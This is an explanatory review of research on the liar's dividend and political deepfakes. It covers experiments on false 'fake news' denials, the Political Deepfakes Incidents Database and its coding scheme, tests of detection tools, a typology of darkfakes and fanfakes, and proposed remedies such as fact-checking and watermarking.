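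PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which doctored videos hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers realized the videos were fake. Convincing people that a video is fake may therefore not fully restore their opinion of the politician.

In the four studies that compared the claims with silence, the claims had no significant effect on trust in the media. Trust had limited room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of people who saw no reply said they trusted the media. Critics expect years of repeated claims to erode trust, and one short reply is a weak test of that.

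### Does the talk of misinformation matter?

Almost any answer might do better than silence, so in Study 3 the researchers compared the uncertainty reply with two older ways of handling a scandal: a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and an apology modeled on a real one by Murtha.

The misinformation claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, a statistically significant difference. The plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology. Testing whether mentioning misinformation made the difference requires comparing the two denials with each other. The misinformation claim raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than the plain denial did, which was not significant (p = 0.167). Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.15, so mentioning misinformation may have added nothing or a moderate amount.

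Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes. If an environment full of misinformation gives liars a special benefit, a denial that points to that environment should work better than one that doesn't. Study 3 could not show that it does, and this matters more than any other result for the idea behind the article's title. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this and allow that today's liars may gain no more than liars always have. They also suggest that plain denials may work better than they used to, because listeners now think of fake news without prompting. Study 3 can't test that, since all its respondents lived in the same environment.

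A formal model shows what a better test would need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the chance, in a voter's mind, that a genuine recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. Let p be the share of recordings that she thinks are fabricated, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the chance is

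p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A hypothetical detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If it doesn't flag a recording, a voter who thinks one recording in ten is fake should put the chance that this one is fake at 2%. If she thinks half are fake, the chance for the same recording rises to 17%. An experiment could test this by changing how common people believe fakes to be, then showing them a plain denial. If the denial worked better on those who had learned that fakes were common, that would be direct evidence for Chesney and Citron's argument. But the model covers only belief, so it would miss any support that a denial wins in other ways.

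Study 3 did find a difference in trust in the media. Compared with the apology, the misinformation claim lowered belief in the scandal by 0.33 standard deviations and trust in the media by 0.12. The plain denial had similar effects, of 0.25 and 0.09. An apology confirms that the report was true, so it would be expected to increase belief in the scandal. It may also raise trust in the journalists who reported it. The difference in trust may therefore come from the apology raising trust rather than the false claim lowering it, which would be consistent with the null results when the claim was compared with silence.

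### A German experiment on video

The finding that video evidence is hard to deny rests on surveys from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used tools that generate realistic images and video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, call the finding premature. They argue that deepfakes have since become more realistic and that people hear about them far more often, so a genuine video no longer settles whether a report is true. They also point out that respondents had found half of the earlier videos somewhat familiar. People tend to believe information more readily when they have seen it before, which could have made those videos harder to deny.

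The three psychologists, at the University of Würzburg, ran their own experiment in early 2024. They used real footage of two American state politicians slurring their words during speeches: Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. German participants, few of whom would know either politician, imagined finding a clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented reply in which the politician either apologized or said the video was a deepfake. The researchers excluded careless answers, which left 182 participants, most of them students.

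| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Deepfake claim | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that Phelan's video was manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that Comey's video was manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, which is ten times the advantage over an apology that the American team found for written reports. The claim also made people more inclined to think a genuine video was manipulated, although for Comey they ended up close to "undecided". Trust in the media again did not change. This is good evidence that a false deepfake claim can make viewers doubt real footage, and it weakens any general statement that video is safe from the liar's dividend.

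The German result does not overturn the earlier American one, because the two teams used different comparisons. The Americans compared a deepfake claim with silence and never tested an apology in response to video. The Germans compared the claim with an apology and had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for slurring through a speech can read as an admission of drinking at work, which would lower people's opinion of a politician's leadership. Some or even most of the gap could come from the apology hurting the politician.

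The team's own analysis is compatible with this. They estimated that 0.20 points of the total 1.22-point effect, or about a sixth, came through the belief that the video was manipulated, and the rest came from something else.

The studies also differ in what they measured, who took part and what the videos showed. People can rate a politician as competent and decisive without being willing to vote for them, and the German participants had no vote to cast and no party of their own involved. Slurred speech may also be easier to explain away than a clear offensive sentence, since slowing down a recording can produce a similar effect. Because everyone watched a video, the experiment can't show whether text would have been easier to deny.

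Both results could therefore be right. A deepfake claim may help a politician only slightly more than saying nothing but much more than confessing. Grohmann and colleagues knew of only one earlier series of experiments on the question, the American one, and they recommend adding a group that sees no reply. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by showing everyone the same unfamiliar video and comparing silence, a plain denial, an apology and a deepfake claim.

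## How does her group track political deepfakes, and what does she recommend?

The liar's dividend experiments were about real reports that politicians call fake, but Schiff's lab also collects actual fakes. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID), a public collection of political deepfakes and "cheapfakes", which are misleading media made with simple editing or by removing context. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, according to Daniel Schiff's CV.

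### Why collect real cases?

Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether deepfakes convince people, change their opinions or escape detection, often using fakes they had made themselves. Such experiments can isolate an effect, but they can't show who makes political deepfakes and why, or what happens after someone posts one. Existing collections of deepfakes mainly served engineers building detection software.

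Other researchers were already recording harm from AI in general. The AI Incident Database, for example, had more than 500 cases by 2023. But the harm from political misinformation is harder to identify than an injury, because people see many messages over time, some of which contradict each other. Walker and colleagues therefore borrowed categories from the incident databases and added others from political science and communication research.

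### How a case gets in

The team began collecting cases in June 2023 and included some from as early as 2017. They start with news reports about prominent deepfakes, then follow links to other articles and social media posts, a method called snowball sampling. A case qualifies if it shows or comments on a prominent political figure or group, or on an important political issue or event.

Researchers then code each case by hand. To judge authenticity, they note whether the person sharing the item presented it as real, whether any outside source has verified or debunked it, and whether it has visible flaws such as extra fingers or blurred faces. Visible flaws become a weaker clue as image generators improve, so outside sources matter most. The database also includes real images that someone had wrongly called deepfakes, which makes it useful for studying false denials.

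One of the cases is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly pushed down the US stock market in 2023. Walker and colleagues give only one of its codes, which lists the real harm as financial loss. The other entries in the last column illustrate how the scheme would apply.

| What coders record | Options or details | The Pentagon image |
|---|---|---|
| Source and sharer | Name, type or occupation, location, followers | The account that first posted it, and those that spread it |
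| Target | Person or organization, and any response | The US Defense Department |
| Goal | Satire, education, reputational damage, political interference and others | Unclear from the image alone |
| Harm depicted | Violence, property damage, discrimination and others | Violence and property damage |
| Real harm reported | Financial loss, political interference, violence and others | Financial loss |
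| Framing | Conflict, human interest, morality, responsibility, economic consequences | Probably conflict |
| Narrative | Hero, villain, plot and moral | No visible villain, unless the post names one |

The scheme's most useful feature is that it separates the harm a fake depicts from the harm it causes. The Pentagon image depicted an attack that never happened, but it caused a market loss. That loss was unusually easy to measure because market prices are recorded minute by minute. There is no such record when a fake makes a few thousand people slightly more cynical.

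### What the records leave out

The original design covered mainly American cases and English-language sources. It left out audio-only fakes, partly to keep the first phase manageable and partly because people tend to believe what they see. The team also excluded highly inflammatory sexual or violent material to protect users, so the database probably undercounts sexual deepfakes of politicians. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that coders must infer a creator's goal, so two careful people could disagree about whether a cruel video is satire or an attempt to ruin someone.

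The way cases enter the database also makes it a poor measure of how common deepfakes are. Nobody knows how many political fakes people post in total, and the ones reporters notice are not a random sample. If newspapers became more interested in deepfakes, the count could rise even if people made no more of them.

Researchers also can't tell from the records alone whether a fake changed any votes, because a video's view count doesn't show how its viewers would have voted without it. They would need a comparison, for instance between similar voters who did and did not see the video. Walker and colleagues present the database as a starting point for such studies.

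### Size and use

By the fall of 2026 the database had grown to 3,053 reports. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,059 of its videos, all coded as deepfakes or uncertain. They estimate that about 39% showed a scene that could pass as news footage, most often a speech. The rest were mostly satire or fantasy, such as politicians dancing or starring in films. The estimate is approximate because the team sorted the videos with keyword rules, which matched their own reading in 78% of the 60 videos they checked. They corrected the estimate for these errors.

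Far fewer cases are firmly verified. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) included only items from 2018 to September 2025 that outside sources had verified, which left 232 images and 173 videos. Walker and Daniel Schiff co-wrote that study, but Kaylyn Schiff did not.

The team used these items to test detection software. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item, so guessing would score 50%. The best detectors from universities and government programs scored about 75% on images and 74% on videos, while OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 97% and 85%. All three commercial detection tools were less accurate on videos than calling everything fake, which would be right about 82% of the time because most of the videos were fake. The tests date from September 2025, and newer models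 may do better, but the results show why software that works on laboratory fakes can't be assumed to work on compressed clips from social media.

### Darkfakes, glowfakes, foefakes and fanfakes

Schiff and five co-authors later used the database to ask what political deepfakes are trying to do. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classify them by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject. They applied this to a sample from the 2024 US presidential election:

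| Type | Definition | Share | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Realistic and negative | 11.6% (8 cases) | Detection and quick debunking |
| Glowfake | Realistic and positive | 10.1% (7 cases) | Teaching people about propaganda |
| Foefake | Unrealistic and negative | 34.8% (24 cases) | Debate over the limits of satire and fair use |
| Fanfake | Unrealistic and positive | 43.5% (30 cases) | Attention to how online culture shapes political participation |

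The case numbers follow from the percentages, which fit 69 cases rather than the 70 that the article mentions.

A darkfake might show a candidate confessing to a crime, while a glowfake might show one giving a powerful speech that never took place. A foefake could turn an opponent into Darth Vader. Several of the fanfakes used P'Nut, a pet squirrel famous on Instagram before officials euthanized it, to rally support for Donald Trump. Wack and colleagues argue that such images may influence people through humor and emotion, even if they deceive no one.

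They conclude that most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead. This is true of their sample, but the sample is small. Even if it were random, finding eight darkfakes out of 69 would fit a true share of about 6% to 21%. The most successful darkfakes may also be missing, because a fake that nobody exposes never appears in a news story about deepfakes. The researchers also found that people were no more likely to make darkfakes with newer AI tools than with traditional editing, but with so few darkfakes they could have detected only a very large difference.

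The 39% in *CivicBench* and the 22% of this sample that was realistic measure different things, since a video can be set at a press conference and still be absurd. Both figures suggest that realistic fakes are a minority of the recorded cases.

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026), from Northwestern University, provides a partial outside check. The researchers examined 231 deepfakes posted between May and December 2024, including 24 audio clips. They took some from the PDID and the rest from fact-checkers and Google Alerts, so the two sets of cases may overlap. Because they didn't sort the fakes by realism or tone, their data cannot confirm how rare darkfakes were.

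Postiglione and colleagues report that 119 of the deepfakes "targeted" Republicans, 82 targeted Democrats and 30 targeted both. But they counted anyone who appeared in a fake as a target, so a picture of Trump as a superhero would count the same as one of him in handcuffs. Wack and colleagues' categories would separate the two, which matters because flattering fakes are so common.

The Northwestern team also found that deepfakes tended to appear a few days before major campaign events, and they advise platforms and public agencies to monitor more closely at those times. But 149 of the 231 deepfakes appeared on six days in August, around the Democratic National Convention, and there was no significant rise before the fall debates or Election Day, so one burst seems to account for much of the pattern. If most of those deepfakes were fanfakes and foefakes, as in the Purdue sample, the people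 doing the extra monitoring would also spend much of their time on jokes and tributes.

### Four remedies

In a 2024 commentary for Brookings, Schiff and colleagues recommended four responses to deepfakes and to false claims about them.

The first recommendation is to fact-check the politician's denial as well as the original story. It has the most direct support from their own work, though they tested it only in Study 2. *Cry "Fake News" and Gain Support* (De Kleer, 2024) summarizes the result as showing that fact-checking can eliminate the gains from the lie. The Brookings piece more cautiously calls it "some evidence". Respondents saw the correction immediately, whether or not they would have looked for one. Outside an experiment, many people don't seek out fact-checks or don't trust the organizations that publish them. Fact-checks have also become harder to deliver. Reuters' *AI deepfakes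 blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

They also recommend labels and watermarks, which can be visible or hidden in a file, and which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all promised in some form by 2024. But they warned that people must understand the labels and trust the companies behind them, and that nobody had yet made a watermark that users could not remove. Watermarks can still be removed. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes a tool, built by researchers there, that can strip the watermark from any AI-generated image without knowing how the watermark works. Lin and colleagues point out that labels can also mislead, because people may trust a cheapfake that has no label. A missing watermark can't settle a dispute over a genuine recording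 either, since a politician can always say that someone removed it.

GRAIL has begun to study labels directly. Daniel Schiff's CV lists a 2025 conference presentation, "Watering Down Watermarks: The Effectiveness of Labeling Deepfakes". The title suggests disappointing results, but the entry doesn't include any. It also lists no co-authors, so it is unclear whether Kaylyn Schiff took part.

The third proposal is education about media and AI, in schools, universities and public campaigns. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun describes a study in which written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting deepfakes of politicians. Schiff and her co-authors warn, however, that raising awareness of deepfakes can also make people more uncertain and distrustful. A lesson that made people suspicious of everything would help them catch fakes, just as calling every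 video fake scores well on the PDID's videos, but it would also add to the liar's dividend, as Chesney and Citron feared. Tests of media and AI education therefore need to include genuine recordings and measure whether people still believe them.

Walker and colleagues' last proposal is to keep tracking deepfakes, and they offer the PDID as their own contribution. They suggest that its records could inform legislation, such as a bill then pending in Indiana to restrict "fabricated media" close to elections. The main difficulty is that coding cases by hand takes staff and money. They had planned to let the public report cases and to automate some of the work.

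Schiff made similar recommendations in a CNN interview with Michael Smerconish. She pointed to fact-checking as a way to counter false claims of misinformation and mentioned new efforts to watermark AI content, according to Purdue University's *Research on the “Liar’s Dividend” Gains Attention*.

### The 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 midterms, campaigns were using deepfakes openly. In one advertisement, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed a realistic AI version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, with "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. The ad resembles a darkfake, although the AI version was reading social media posts that Talarico had written years earlier. A fact-checker would have to explain that the recording was fake but most of the words were his, which is more complicated than saying "this is fake".

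Reuters interviewed Daniel Schiff for its article, and the views in it are his rather than Kaylyn Schiff's. He said politicians do harm by normalizing such videos, and research suggests disclaimers don't stop false advertisements from persuading voters. By March 2026, 28 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising, and most required disclosure rather than banning the fakes. If he is right about disclaimers, voters in those states may learn that a video is fake and still think less of the person in it.
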